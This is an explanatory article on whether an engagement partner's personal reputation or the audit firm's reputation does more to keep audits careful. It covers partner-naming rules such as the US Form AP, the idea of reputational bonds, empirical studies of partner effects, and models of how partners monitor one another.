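# Individual partner reputation versus audit firm reputation

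## Who signs an audit and how a reputation can guarantee it

In an audit, accountants from an outside firm test whether the financial statements prepared by a company's directors give a fair picture of the business. They publish their opinion in an audit report, which the company issues with the statements. Most countries require listed companies to have an audit every year. The audit is meant to make the statements believable to shareholders, who own the company but do not run it. They depend on figures from the directors, whose own performance those figures measure.

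An audit firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC are the largest) accepts the appointment and issues the report. The engagement partner, a member of the firm, leads the work for that client and is responsible for it. An audit fails when the auditor approves accounts that turn out to be materially wrong or breaks auditing standards. After a failure, clients and investors may lose faith in the firm, the partner or both, and the prospect of that loss should make auditors careful. There is disagreement about whether the firm's reputation or the partner's does more to keep them careful. This matters in practice because a legislature or regulator can decide whether the public learns the partner's name.

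### The partner's work and the firm's

In *Shareholder involvement* (2005), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a working party of British auditors, company representatives and users of accounts described how firms divide audit work. The firm assigns each audit to one individual, normally a partner (a co-owner of the firm) but occasionally a director or senior manager. That individual is responsible for the overall quality of the audit and sets the standard for the team. Ethical rules also require the partner to look for threats to the team's independence from the client, and to give up the engagement if no safeguard reduces a threat to an acceptable level. A partner usually leads several audits in the same year, and the audited companies form the partner's client portfolio.

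On the audit of a listed company, a second, independent partner joins the engagement partner in making all the significant judgements. If the two disagree, they must go to the firm's ethics partner. Most firms that do such audits also require the engagement partner to consult a panel of senior or technical colleagues on difficult judgements and new accounting questions. Such reviews, internal inspections, partner assignments and pay rules make up the firm's quality control system.

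A bad audit can therefore start with the partner or with the firm, and US regulators have seen both. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of US public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, must approve its rules. In a rule filing that the SEC published as *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2016), the PCAOB reported that quality varied between audits within the same firm, regardless of firm-wide controls. It also reported penalizing firms for putting a partner who lacked the necessary competence in charge of a public company's audit.

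### Why the quality stays hidden

An investor has little evidence for judging the quality of an audit. The audit report is largely standard wording, and the working papers, which record what the team tested and what it accepted, stay in the firm's files. If the accounts were sound, a careless audit produces the same opinion as a careful one, and the difference may never become known. The client sees more. Its finance staff know how many auditors came and what they asked for, and its audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) meets the partner. But they cannot easily tell how hard the team challenged the answers it received, and managers with something to hide would prefer that it didn't challenge them.

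Researchers have the same difficulty. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues, 2019), a study of the US naming rule, had no direct measure of audit quality, so it used several indirect ones. These included the chance that a company misstated its accounts, the chance that its auditor gave a wrong opinion on its internal controls, and the part of its reported profit that depends most on managers' discretion.

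American investors have relied on the size and reputation of the audit firm because they had nothing better to go by, according to the PCAOB's filing with the SEC. The PCAOB has also considered making firms publish performance figures for the whole firm and for each audit. The Board set that project aside after Donald Trump was elected president and reopened it for comment in June 2026 (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). By late November, the Board's agenda page, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, listed the figures only as a subject for research.

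### The reputational bond

If buyers cannot inspect the work, auditors need another reason to do it well. The threat of a lawsuit after a failure is one, and reputation is another. Tseng (2014), in *Study of Auditor Reputation under the Dual Attestation System in Taiwan*, reviews laboratory experiments by the accounting researcher Brian Mayhew and others that show how reputation can work. When investors in the experiments rewarded managers for hiring reputable auditors, managers kept asking for such auditors, and auditors built a reputation for good work and kept working well to protect it. If investors had ignored who the auditor was, managers would have had no reason to pay for a good reputation, and auditors would have had no reason to earn one.

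A reputational bond is the future income or standing that a person or firm would lose if others learned that their work was bad. The word "bond" comes from the deposit that a contractor leaves with a customer and forfeits if the job proves defective. An auditor deposits no money, but stands to lose the difference between what they earn with a good reputation and what they could expect to earn with a damaged one. A partner who could move to an equally well-paid job the day after a scandal therefore has no bond.

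Whether the bond deters carelessness depends on more than its size. A partner who thinks only of money will avoid careless work when

gain from careless work < p × q × L

Here p is the chance that the failure comes to light, q is the chance that people then attribute it to this partner, and L is the present value of what the partner loses if they do. The gain on the left may be the cost saved when the team works fewer hours, or a fee that the partner keeps by giving way to a client who threatens to leave.

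The following figures are invented to show the orders of magnitude. Suppose a partner earns £800,000 a year, would earn £300,000 after a public failure, and has ten years left to work. At a discount rate of 5%, which allows for later money being worth less than money now, the loss of £500,000 a year has a present value (L) of about £3.9 million. Now suppose that careless work has a 5% chance of coming to light and that, if it does, there is an even chance that people blame this partner. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × £3.9 million, or about £97,000, which is roughly six weeks of the partner's present income. The bond would still deter a partner who would save £50,000 by cutting corners, but not one who would keep a client worth £200,000 by doing so.

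Because the three terms are multiplied, a low value for any one of them makes the expected loss small. If q falls to 10% because outsiders cannot find out who led the audit, the expected loss in the example drops to about £19,000. If q rises to 100%, the expected loss is about £193,000, so perfect identification could at most double the deterrent in this example. Doubling p, for instance through more inspections, would have the same effect. The deterrent also weakens with age, since the same partner with three working years left has only about £1.4 million at stake and an expected loss of about £34,000.

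The condition leaves out some things that matter later. Careful auditors sometimes miss a well-hidden fraud. If outsiders punish every failure alike, careful partners also bear some of the loss, and the threat of that loss deters carelessness only to the extent that carelessness makes failure more likely. The condition also leaves out partners' pride and their fear of courts and prosecutors. The same condition applies to a firm, with the firm's own gain and its own L. For a firm, q is close to one because its name is on the report.

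### Four parties who can make the partner pay

L is the sum of the losses that investors, clients, the partner's own firm and regulators can impose. These parties differ in how likely they are to blame the right person and in how they can do damage.

Investors don't pay the partner, so they have no fees to withdraw. They act through the companies they own. After a failed audit, they can mark down the shares of the partner's other clients, suspecting that those audits were poor too. This spread of doubt to an auditor's other clients or colleagues is called contagion. Investors can also vote on a board's choice of auditor. US shareholders receive more than two thousand proposals a year to ratify that choice, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large holders, told the PCAOB that its members would use a partner's track record when deciding how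 to vote.

Clients have more direct power over a partner. A company can change its audit firm, or keep the firm and ask for another partner, and a company looking for a new auditor can refuse a partner with a bad history. The partner's own firm sets the partner's pay, assigns clients and can end the partnership. Regulators can fine, suspend or bar an auditor, and they can examine the rest of the partner's work more closely. Even before the public knew partners' names, the PCAOB's staff used a partner's history in choosing which audits to inspect, and some firms closely tracked their partners' quality records, according to the SEC's notice.

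A partner identification rule, which is a law or regulation that makes the engagement partner's name public, therefore gives some of these parties much more new information than others. The firm always knew who led the audit, and an inspector could find out. The client knew its own partner, but perhaps not how that partner's other audits had turned out. The investor usually knew only the firm. A naming rule raises q chiefly for investors and for companies that have not yet hired the partner, and it adds to deterrence only to the extent that those two groups act on what they learn. The PCAOB expected them to, and wrote that disclosure would create "an additional reputation risk", but the large firms replied that partners already had enough reason to protect their reputations.

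### Where the name appears

China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States all publish the name, but not in the same place or at the same speed.

| Country or territory | Who is identifiable | Where the name appears | When the public can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Lead partner and concurring partner | Signatures on the audit report, beside the firm's name | With the report |
| China | The signing auditors, normally two | Signatures on the audit report, beside the firm's name | With the report |
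| United Kingdom | Engagement partner | Signature on the audit report, on behalf of the firm | With the report |
| United States | Engagement partner | Form AP, in an online database; the report itself needs only the firm's signature | Up to 35 days after the report first appears in an SEC filing, or 10 days if that filing is a registration statement |

Under Taiwan's system of dual attestation, the lead partner organizes the audit and the concurring partner reviews it, but Tseng explains that both bear the same criminal and administrative responsibility. The accounting profession complained in 2010 that this was unreasonable because the concurring partner does not carry out the work. The audit report does not always identify which partner led the audit, though practitioners told Tseng that the lead partner usually signs on the left or at the top. The Taiwan Economic Journal, a commercial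 data service, collects the partners' names for every public company, along with their audit opinions and any sanctions against them, so anyone with access can compile a partner's record.

In China, too, individual auditors sign. Normally there are two signatories, one who reviewed the audit and one who ran it, so a Chinese "signing auditor" is not always an engagement partner in the British or American sense. Researchers studying China and Taiwan often have to choose which of the two signatories to follow, or follow both.

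Until the 2000s, British law required only the firm's name on an audit report. Under the Companies Act 1985, a person authorised by the firm signed on its behalf, and readers could not tell who that person was. In 2005, members of an ICAEW working party disagreed about whether the partner should be named. The users of accounts wanted the name, while the auditors and the companies thought the disadvantages greater. Because a draft European directive was about to settle the matter, the working party recommended that the engagement partner sign in person on behalf of the firm, with an exemption for cases such as companies that face campaigns of violence. The European Union adopted the directive in 2006, and the Companies Act 2006 put the requirement into British law. The partner signs as "senior statutory auditor" for financial years that began on or after 6 April 2008.

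### The American route to Form AP

The United States took longer and ended with something weaker than a signature. The PCAOB's advisory group discussed requiring a personal signature in 2005, 2007 and 2008, and in October 2008 a Treasury advisory committee urged the Board to consider it. A Board member recounted this history in *Statement on Concept Release on Requiring the Engagement Partner to Sign* and said investors wanted the partner "to put his or her own reputation on the line".

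The concept release, a paper for testing an idea before any formal proposal, followed on 28 July 2009. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the PCAOB gave two ways a signature might improve audits. Signing could sharpen the partner's own sense of accountability, and the public would learn who was responsible. Only the second requires anyone to look up the name, since having to sign a document may be enough to make a person take more care over it.

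The PCAOB abandoned the idea of a partner's signature after the first round of comment. In October 2011 it proposed instead that the firm continue to sign the report, that the report name the partner in a separate sentence, and that the firm include a list of partners in its annual filing. In December 2013 it dropped the list, which would have come too late to be of much use, and kept the sentence. On 30 June 2015 it suggested naming the partner on a new form instead of in the report.

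The law on new share issues was the main reason the partner's name went on a separate form instead of in the audit report. A company that offers securities to the public files a registration statement, which contains or refers to its audit reports. Firms feared that a partner named in those reports would have to give formal consent under section 7 of the Securities Act of 1933 and could face claims from buyers under section 11. The PCAOB believed that neither should follow if the name appeared only on the form, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules* (2016). Investor groups called the form second best. Board members called it a compromise, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB approves rule for naming audit engagement partner* (2015), and voted for it unanimously on 15 December 2015. The SEC approved it on 9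 May 2016, and the requirement has applied to every public company audit report issued since 31 January 2017.

The result was Rule 3211, which requires the audit firm to file Form AP for each such report. The PCAOB's instructions (*Form AP*) require the firm to give the partner's full name and a ten-digit Partner ID. A partner who changes firms receives a new number, but the new firm must also list the old ones, so readers can still trace the partner's earlier audits. Anyone can search the filings in the PCAOB's AuditorSearch database. The form does not show whether a partner's clients have had restatements (corrections of accounts they had already published) or whether a regulator has disciplined the partner, so readers must match the name to other sources to find out. An investor who reads an annual report on the day it is published may have to wait five weeks even for the name, unless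 the firm has chosen to include it in the audit report.

Rule 3211 is still in force in late 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce had asked for it to lapse after five years unless a review showed benefits, but the SEC declined. The PCAOB's current version, *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards Rule 3211 (Amended)*, differs from the 2016 text in *Rule 3210. Amendments* only in a note on audits that two firms divide between them. The duty to file and both deadlines are the same, and the PCAOB's agenda in late November included no project to change them.

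The instructions to Form AP, but not Rule 3211 itself, will change on 15 December 2026. The PCAOB (2025) postponed the change to that date along with QC 1000, its new standard for firms' quality control systems. Bramwell (2025), in *PCAOB Releases New Resource for Auditors on Form AP*, reports that the Board's staff were still finding many mistakes in firms' forms eight years after filing began, such as wrong dates for the audit report and wrong figures for other firms' share of the audit hours.

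## The case that the partner's own name is what matters

People who want partners named argue that an audit is only as good as the person who leads it, and that reputation keeps people careful only when it is their own. Few of them want to remove the firm's name. The PCAOB's advisers, for example, discussed a personal signature that would have appeared beside the firm's.

### What a signature was meant to change

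The PCAOB's 2009 concept release gave two reasons for a partner's signature: partners would feel more accountable, and the public would know who they were. Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member, collected support for the first reason from people who prepare accounts and people who read them. Arnie Hanish, chief accounting officer of the drug company Eli Lilly, said, "You get different behaviors when somebody has to put their name on something." Four accounting academics told the Board that nobody had studied partner signatures directly, but that auditors who expect to answer for a judgement work harder, agree more with one another and handle information with less bias.

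Supporters often compared the idea with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts. Another PCAOB board member thought the idea worth exploring but saw a flaw in the comparison. Before the Act, executives with accounting problems routinely said they had not understood the accounts. Engagement partners rarely deny responsibility for an audit report, so a signature would remove an excuse they seldom use. This objection weakens the comparison more than it weakens the psychological claim, because a partner can accept responsibility after a failure without having felt much of it during the work.

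The second reason is that a name lets outsiders compile a track record of which companies the partner has audited, how many had to restate their accounts, and whether a regulator has ever punished the partner. The PCAOB expected commercial databases to do this, as one already did in Taiwan. Its chairman, James Doty, described the disclosure plan as a way "to use the motivating power of our markets", according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Proposes Form for Disclosing Audit Engagement Partner*.

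When the Board proposed printing the partner's name in the audit report without a signature, the Council of Institutional Investors said it would have preferred a signature but that the name alone had "most of the potential benefits". The Accountant quotes the Council as calling a partner's track record "information that many investors demand and deserve to know". The Council was disappointed when the Board moved the name to Form AP in 2015. According to *What's in a Name?*, the Council replied that auditors communicate with investors mainly through the report, and that a name printed there would be available immediately.

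Harris also regretted the change. He had hoped that signing a widely read document would strengthen partners' sense of responsibility. The difference between signing and being named affects how to read the later evidence. British partners sign and the public learns their names, so an improvement in British audits could come from either. American partners don't sign in their own name, so any effect of Form AP has to come from their being identifiable.

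### How a firm's name hides its partners

The argument for publishing a track record starts from the claim that partners in the same firm differ in quality. Suppose a firm has 100 partners with equal numbers of clients. Ninety are careful, and 1% of their audits fail. Ten are careless, and 6% of theirs fail. An investor who knows only the firm's name expects 1.5% of its audits to fail, whoever leads them. That estimate is too high for the careful partners and far too low for the careless ones. The PCAOB made the same point in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016), where it called a firm's reputation "an imprecise signal" of audit quality.

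The firm's partners also share the cost of a failure. If one bad audit costs this firm £10 million in future profits, and the partners divide profits equally, the partner responsible loses £100,000 and the other 99 lose £9.9 million between them. Investors and clients who know only the firm cannot penalise the partner responsible. The firm can cut that partner's pay, but it may hesitate if the partner brings in large fees. Some people who wrote to the PCAOB thought a public reputation could be "a powerful antidote to internal pressures" of this kind.

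Until a partner's name is public, the part of their reputational bond that depends on investors and prospective clients goes unused. The strongest form of the argument, that the whole bond goes unused, is overstated because the partner's own firm and clients always knew who led the audit.

The behaviour of audit committees gives the argument some support. According to the SEC's notice, it is not unusual for the committee at a large company to interview several candidates before a new engagement partner takes over. These committees evidently do not treat partners at the same firm as interchangeable. Supporters of disclosure want shareholders to have some of the same information when they vote on the auditor. In remarks published in Compliance Week, a PCAOB member asked why shareholders in BNP Paribas could see the partner's name when shareholders in Citigroup could not.

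### Evidence that partners differ

Clean accounts can result from a good partner or an honest client, so researchers have to separate the two. They often start with a statistical model that controls for the client's size, debts, profits and other features, then add a separate term for each partner, known as a fixed effect. If these terms improve the model's fit, the quality of the accounts varies with the partner in ways the client's measured features do not explain.

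Gul, Wu and Yang used Chinese records in *Do Individual Auditors Affect Audit Quality?* (2013) and found that individual auditors' effects on audit quality were statistically significant and large enough to matter economically. Some of the auditors who signed the reports may have reviewed the work instead of running it.

In *The relative importance of auditor characteristics versus client factors in explaining audit quality*, Cameran, Campa and Francis (2022) found that partner effects in the United Kingdom outweighed both firm and local office effects, and made up 25% of the variation that their model explained. Francis wrote the next year that the ranking was "the opposite of what I previously believed". Because the 25% is a share of only the explained variation, it does not mean that knowing the partner lets anyone predict how a particular audit will turn out.

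Firms choose which partner audits which client, and this is the weak point in such comparisons. In *Does the Identity of Engagement Partners Matter?*, Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni (2015) found that Swedish partners who made reporting errors tended to repeat them. William Kinney pointed out in a published reply that the study did not allow for how firms assign partners. If they send their best partners to their riskiest clients, a good auditor could have a record full of problems. Kinney also noted that many of the results came from private companies, and that the accuracy of going-concern opinions (warnings that a company may not survive the coming year) is a poorer measure of audit quality than misstated accounts.

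One way to reduce this problem is to follow clients as their partners change. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans did this in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2015). American partners' names were not yet public, so they identified partners by noting which auditors were copied on companies' letters to the SEC. Material restatements rose substantially after a new partner took over, apparently because new partners rejected figures that their predecessors had accepted. New partners may notice more because they are seeing the books for the first time, whether or not they are better auditors.

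Taiwan offers evidence that investors notice the differences. Aobdia, Lin and Petacchi (2015), in *Capital market consequences of audit partner quality*, asked whether the partner's identity told investors anything that the firm's name did not. They rated partners by their clients' discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends most on managers' judgement, and treated lower accruals as a sign of a better partner. They then looked at how strongly share prices responded to unexpected profits. In simplified form, the relationship is

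share return = a + b × surprise + c × (surprise × partner quality)

Aobdia, Lin and Petacchi found that the same good or bad news moved a company's share price further when the company had a better audit partner, as we would expect if investors trust that partner's figures more. Share prices also rose when a company replaced a weaker partner with a stronger one, and companies with better partners sold their shares at a smaller discount when they went public.

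Discretionary accruals reflect the client's accounts as much as the partner's work, so some of this pattern could arise because well-run companies attract good partners. The researchers got similar results when they rated partners by their history of regulatory sanctions, which makes that explanation less likely. But investors in Taiwan could buy ready-made records on partners, and the PCAOB cautioned that foreign results might not apply to the American market.

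More recent American evidence comes from *Can individual auditors' career advancements predict audit partner quality?* (2026), which uses hand-collected professional networking profiles of more than 2,000 partners. Partners who had moved from a less prestigious firm to a more prestigious one did better audits, judged by discretionary accruals and going-concern opinions. The result held when the author reweighted the sample to make the two groups of partners more alike. In ten interviews, partners gave reasons for starting at a less prestigious firm that had little to do with ability, such as a recession or a wish to live in a particular place.

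The author concludes that the moves corrected mistakes in the first round of hiring. If so, an auditor's name is useful to investors because it lets them look up the auditor's career history. But the more prestigious firms had recognized these auditors' ability without public disclosure, so the result also shows how much employers can learn privately.

### The partner's wealth as a bond

A partner can have more at stake than future earnings. In *Auditing standards, legal liability, and auditor wealth* (1993), the economist Ronald Dye argued that an auditor's wealth "is in effect a bond he posts". An auditor who can lose more in court has more reason to do an acceptable audit. Reduced to its simplest form, the reasoning is that extra work pays for the auditor when

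cost of the work < fall in the chance of a successful claim × the smaller of W and D

where W is the auditor's wealth and D is the damages. Suppose that damages would be $5 million, and that $20,000 of extra work makes a successful claim one percentage point less likely. An auditor with $1 million saves an expected $10,000 and skips the work. An auditor with $3 million saves $30,000 and does it.

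The idea applies to modern audit firms because most are limited liability partnerships. Their partners are protected from claims over a colleague's negligence, but can still lose personal assets over their own.

In 2024, accounting researchers tested the idea on American partners, using the value of their houses to measure wealth. They took partners' names from Form AP, found their houses in property records and took market values from the property website Zillow. The sample covered 10,771 annual audits from 2016 to 2019 and 2,287 partners, whose houses were worth $1.34 million on average. The researchers compared partners in the same metropolitan area and allowed for differences in workload, experience, gender and the client's finances.

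Partners with more valuable houses had better results. The researchers compared partners whose house values differed by one standard deviation, about $810,000 after allowing for location and other factors:

| Outcome | Average | Difference for the wealthier partner |
|---|---|---|
| Client later makes a material restatement | about 3% of audits | 0.65 percentage points lower |
| Client receives a material SEC letter questioning its annual accounts | about 4% of audits | 0.57 percentage points lower |
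| Audit fee | $2.4 million | 2.5% higher |

The reductions equal 22% of the average restatement rate and 14% of the average rate of SEC letters. The researchers treated higher fees as a sign of more work.

The researchers tested whether wealthier partners simply get cleaner clients. If so, their clients should also have fewer errors in quarterly accounts, which auditors do not audit, but the researchers found no such difference. They also looked at the same clients six years earlier, when rotation rules meant that someone else must have led the audit. The quality of those audits was unrelated to the later partner's house value.

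Competence is harder to rule out. Good auditors earn more and buy better houses, so partners with expensive houses may do better audits because of ability rather than fear of losing the house. To separate the two, the researchers split each partner's house value into gains or losses from the housing market and money the partner had put in from other sources. Partners with signs of professional success, such as working at one of the four largest firms or leading an office, had put in more money. Housing gains were unrelated to those signs, so they are closer to luck. Both parts were associated with better audits on all three measures, which suggests that ability and having more to lose each play a role.

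State law provided another check, because many states protect part of a home's value from creditors and a few, including Florida, protect all of it. Only the home value that creditors could reach was associated with better audits. Dye's argument predicts this, and competence alone does not easily explain it.

The study still measures wealth imperfectly, since it could not subtract mortgages and left out partners who don't own homes. An earlier paper, *The impact of partners' economic incentives on audit quality in Big 4 partnerships* (Dekeyser et al., 2021), found no significant relationship between partners' net wealth and audit quality, though it covered only 67 Belgian partners.

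The American results support the claim that personal stakes make partners more careful. They are weaker support for publishing names, because a court can take a partner's house whether or not investors knew who the partner was. Publication may make lawsuits against partners more common. The researchers found that partners were defendants in four of 22 audit lawsuits from 2017 to 2021, compared with one of 42 in the previous five years, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

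### What outsiders would have to do

If signing alone makes partners more careful, audits should improve once partners start signing, even if nobody looks up the names. For a partner's public track record to matter, investors or companies have to use the names to tell partners apart, and partners with bad records have to lose something as a result.

Telling partners apart takes time because audit failures are rare. The partners in the house-value study averaged fewer than five audits each over the four years. If about 3% of audits lead to a material restatement, and each audit's outcome is independent of the others, 87% of average partners would have a clean record after that many audits, as would 75% of partners whose audits failed twice as often. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of quality, while a restatement is much more informative. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (Aobdia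 and Castellani, 2024) reports that American investors do combine partners' names with restatements to judge audits, and argues that disclosure becomes more valuable as information accumulates.

If investors use the names to mark down the shares of a partner's other clients, those clients' shareholders lose money first. The partner loses nothing unless clients or the firm respond.

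## The case that the firm's name matters more and that naming partners can do harm

The large American audit firms opposed partner signatures from the start. The Center for Audit Quality (2009), a Washington body affiliated with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, set out the objections in its reply to the PCAOB's concept release. The American heads of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC sat on its board, although the Center wrote that its letter did not necessarily give any one firm's view. The Center argued that an audit is the work of a whole firm, so the firm's signature best shows who is responsible.

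### The audit as the firm's product

According to the Center, much of an audit's quality depends on things the engagement partner doesn't control. Several people in the firm usually decide together whether to take on a client. The firm then picks both the engagement partner and the second partner who reviews the work. When a partner has to consult a specialist on a difficult question, larger firms generally require the partner to follow the advice. On the audit of a large company, the partner also relies on teams in other offices and on the firm's checks that staff have the right training and are independent of the client.

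A partner's public record would therefore partly measure the firm. A good partner whose firm trains its staff badly could have more failures than a mediocre partner elsewhere. The objection is weaker when investors compare partners in the same firm, who share the same training and controls. The PCAOB reported that quality varied within firms too.

The Center also argued that partners already answer to everyone able to judge them: the firm, the client's audit committee and regulators. A partner must certify to the firm that the audit followed the firm's policies, and a state board can take away the partner's licence to practise. The Center thought shareholders knew too little about an audit to judge the partner, and might press the audit committee to change partners for poor reasons.

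It expected investors to compile "scorecards" that would count a client's bankruptcy against the partner even when the audit was sound. Partners might then avoid troubled companies. In a later letter, the Center for Audit Quality (2014) added that a partner leading a listed company's audit for the first time would have no visible record, however much experience the partner had with private companies.

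The Center was also unimpressed by the psychological research that supporters of a signature relied on. Many of the experiments used students, or auditors with two to four years' experience, and left out the reviews by superiors that are part of a real audit. These limitations are a good reason not to assume that senior partners would respond the same way, though they aren't evidence that partners would respond differently.

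These objections partly conflict. The Center doubted that naming partners publicly would improve audits, but it also feared that partners would turn away clients to protect their public records. A partner who cares that much about a record could also protect it by working harder. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a worried partner would do. The Center expected partners to rely less on their own judgement and ask for rigid rules. The four largest firms predicted that partners would protect themselves by doing more work than an audit needs.

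### The legal cost of a public name

The firms' legal objections were strongest while the PCAOB planned to print the partner's name in the audit report. Section 11 of the Securities Act, the law they feared most, lets buyers sue over a material error without proving that it caused their loss or that the defendant knew about it.

In its 2014 letter, the Center said that needing the partner's consent could delay a share issue. By the time a company needed it, the partner might have retired, moved to another audit firm or become finance chief of a competitor. A partner who had left would want to check the company's latest figures before accepting the legal risk, but the company might not want to disclose them. The Center also expected naming partners to change lawsuits, because a plaintiff could threaten a partner with personal ruin, then offer to settle in exchange for help against the firm.

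To avoid these problems, the Center for Audit Quality asked the PCAOB to put the partner's name on a form instead. When the PCAOB proposed Form AP, the Center replied that the form would avoid many of the practical and legal difficulties. The American rule therefore meets much of the legal objection, although a plaintiff's lawyer can still look up the partner.

### Why partners who share a name watch each other

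Economists also argue that sharing a firm's name gives partners a reason to monitor one another. In the earlier example of 100 partners who share a £10 million loss equally, the partner responsible loses only £100,000. But so does each of the other 99, which gives them a reason to stop a careless colleague.

Now suppose that the partner's name is public, and that £3 million of the loss falls on the partner personally because clients and investors know whom to blame. The partner loses £3.07 million and each colleague loses £70,000. The partner has far more reason to be careful, but the colleagues have somewhat less reason to intervene, and even a small reduction can matter. If accusing the partner costs £80,000 in lost friendships and time spent on the investigation, a colleague who could prevent the failure by speaking up would do so when the partner's name is private but not when it is public.

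These figures are invented, and they leave out the temptation to let somebody else make the accusation. Firms reduce that temptation by assigning particular people to review each audit, though a reviewer can also decide not to look very hard.

### British partners after 2001

A change in British law came close to testing this argument, though it affected partners' shared liability rather than their shared name. Before 2001, partners in most British audit firms had unlimited liability, so they could all lose their savings and houses in a lawsuit over one partner's audit. From 2001, a firm could remove that threat by becoming a limited liability partnership.

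In *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, Lennox and Li (2012) give the example of a firm with $50 million of its own that loses a $150 million lawsuit. With unlimited liability, the partners lose the $50 million and may have to find another $100 million between them. In a limited liability partnership, they still lose the $50 million, but only the negligent partner has to pay anything more.

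The change could have made audits worse or better. Partners had less to lose from a colleague's negligence, so they had less reason to monitor each other or to pay for training and other controls. But each partner also had more reason to be careful, because a careful partner could no longer lose a house through someone else's mistake. Naming a partner is supposed to have the same two effects.

Lennox and Li studied 392,987 audits by 95 firms between 1999 and 2008, a period in which 38 of the firms switched to limited liability. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in audit quality at the firms that switched with the change at those that didn't over the same years. They measured quality by how often auditors qualified their opinions or added warnings to them, and by clients' discretionary accruals.

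They found no significant change on any measure of quality. The firms that switched also didn't lose market share or have to cut their fees. The fee estimate is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 1.5% unlikely. But the firms' choice of clients did change. The share of their fees from listed companies, which carry more legal risk, rose by 2.7 percentage points, from an average of about 6% before the switch.

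The result counts against the idea that audits quickly get worse when partners have less at stake in each other's work. It is weaker evidence that mutual monitoring doesn't matter, because a loss of monitoring and a gain in personal care could have cancelled each other out. The firms also chose whether to switch, and a firm that already planned to cut quality could have switched for that reason. Less than 3% of the audits were of listed companies. After a switch, partners still shared the firm's name and the capital they had invested in it, typically £100,000 to £400,000 each.

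Lennox and Li contrast their result with a study of China from 2000 to 2004, which found that auditors in partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely to qualify their opinions than auditors in limited companies. A limited company protects even the negligent auditor's personal assets, while a British limited liability partnership does not. This may explain why the results differ, in which case partners' liability for their own mistakes matters more than their liability for colleagues' mistakes. Lennox and Li also suggest that other institutions, which were weaker in China, may have kept British auditors careful.

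### A model in which naming weakens monitoring

In *What's in a Name?*, a 2017 working paper for Economic Research Southern Africa, Somdutta Basu and Suraj Shekhar analysed how partners monitor each other under a naming rule. Cunningham and colleagues later used the same title for their study of the American rule. Basu and Shekhar begin with a simplified model of a customer and a firm with two partners. Some partners always work carefully, while the rest are calculating and work carefully only when it benefits them. The customer doesn't know which type a partner is, but knows the probability, p, that any given partner is always careful.

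The model runs as follows:

1. The firm gives one partner the customer's job and the other partner a job with a fixed fee.
2. The partner on the customer's job works carefully, at a personal cost of c, or carelessly, at no cost. Careful work always succeeds, and careless work fails half the time.
3. Everyone sees the result. There is then an even chance that the partners swap jobs.
4. The customer pays a new fee, equal to the probability that the partner now on the job is always careful. That partner keeps a share α of the fee, which is more than half, and the other partner gets the rest.

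Without names, the customer doesn't know in step 4 whether the partners have swapped. A failure proves that the first partner was careless, but there is an even chance that this partner has gone, so the fee falls only from p to p/2. The two partners share that loss. With names, the fee falls to zero if the careless partner is still on the job and stays at p if the other partner has taken over. A calculating partner therefore works carefully when

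without names: p ≥ 8c

with names: p ≥ 4c/α

Because α is more than a half, the condition is easier to meet with names, which is the usual argument for disclosure. If careful work costs 0.05 and α is 0.8, then without names a calculating partner finds care worthwhile only if the customer thinks at least 40% of partners are always careful. With names, 25% is enough.

Basu and Shekhar then let partners report each other. They also change the odds so that careful work succeeds only half the time and careless work always fails, which means a failure no longer proves carelessness. A partner who takes over the customer's job learns from the files whether the previous partner was careless, and can ask the firm to investigate. Asking has a personal cost, m. An investigation always reveals the truth, and the firm replaces a guilty partner.

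If the customer knows the partners' names, the new partner has no reason to report. The customer can see that somebody else now has the job and pays the new partner the normal fee of p, whatever the previous one did. Without names, a customer who sees a failure and no dismissal suspects that the careless partner is still there, and pays less. The new partner can end that suspicion by getting the careless one dismissed, because the customer then knows that the job has changed hands. Reporting pays when

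m ≤ (α/2) × p × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

where q is the probability that a calculating partner was careful the first time. If α is 0.8 and both p and q are 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.05. The new partner would put up with a personal cost of up to a tenth of the normal fee. If q were 1, there would be nothing to gain. Everyone would put a failure down to bad luck, and nobody's reputation would need rescuing. Monitoring of this kind therefore works only while some partners are still careless.

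The full model adds a client who presses the partner to hide bad news from an investor. When reporting a colleague has no downside and partners' pay depends mainly on their own clients, partners give in to the client less often if their names are public. When reporting has a modest downside and nobody outside the firm rewards it, partners may report each other if their names are hidden but never do so if their names are public. Basu and Shekhar prove that audits are worse when partners are named in some of these cases, but they do not show that such cases are common.

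In another version, the monitor is a reviewer who sees the work before the firm issues its report and gets part of the fee. Naming partners then weakens the reviewer's incentive but need not remove it. If the reviewer corrects a report without investors knowing, investors credit the unnamed partner with honesty, and the reviewer shares in the higher fees that follow. If partners are named, investors see a replacement with an average reputation. This version is closer to actual practice, because a second partner must review each public company audit in the United States before the firm issues its report.

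The result depends most on the assumption that a named partner's disgrace does not hurt colleagues. But under every existing rule, the firm's name is still on the report. If investors and clients still think less of the whole firm after a failure, the partner's colleagues lose money and have a reason to speak up. Evidence on whether doubt spreads to a named partner's colleagues therefore tests the model as well as the partner's reputation.

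Basu and Shekhar also assume that the firm leaves its pay rules unchanged, although they suggest several ways it could respond. It could give reviewers a larger share of the fees from the audits they review, or fine partners who give in to clients and pay the money to the colleague who reported them. In a related model by Lee and Levine, which Basu and Shekhar describe, the firm chooses how much to spend on quality control. In that model, naming partners makes them work harder, and the firm responds by spending less on monitoring them.

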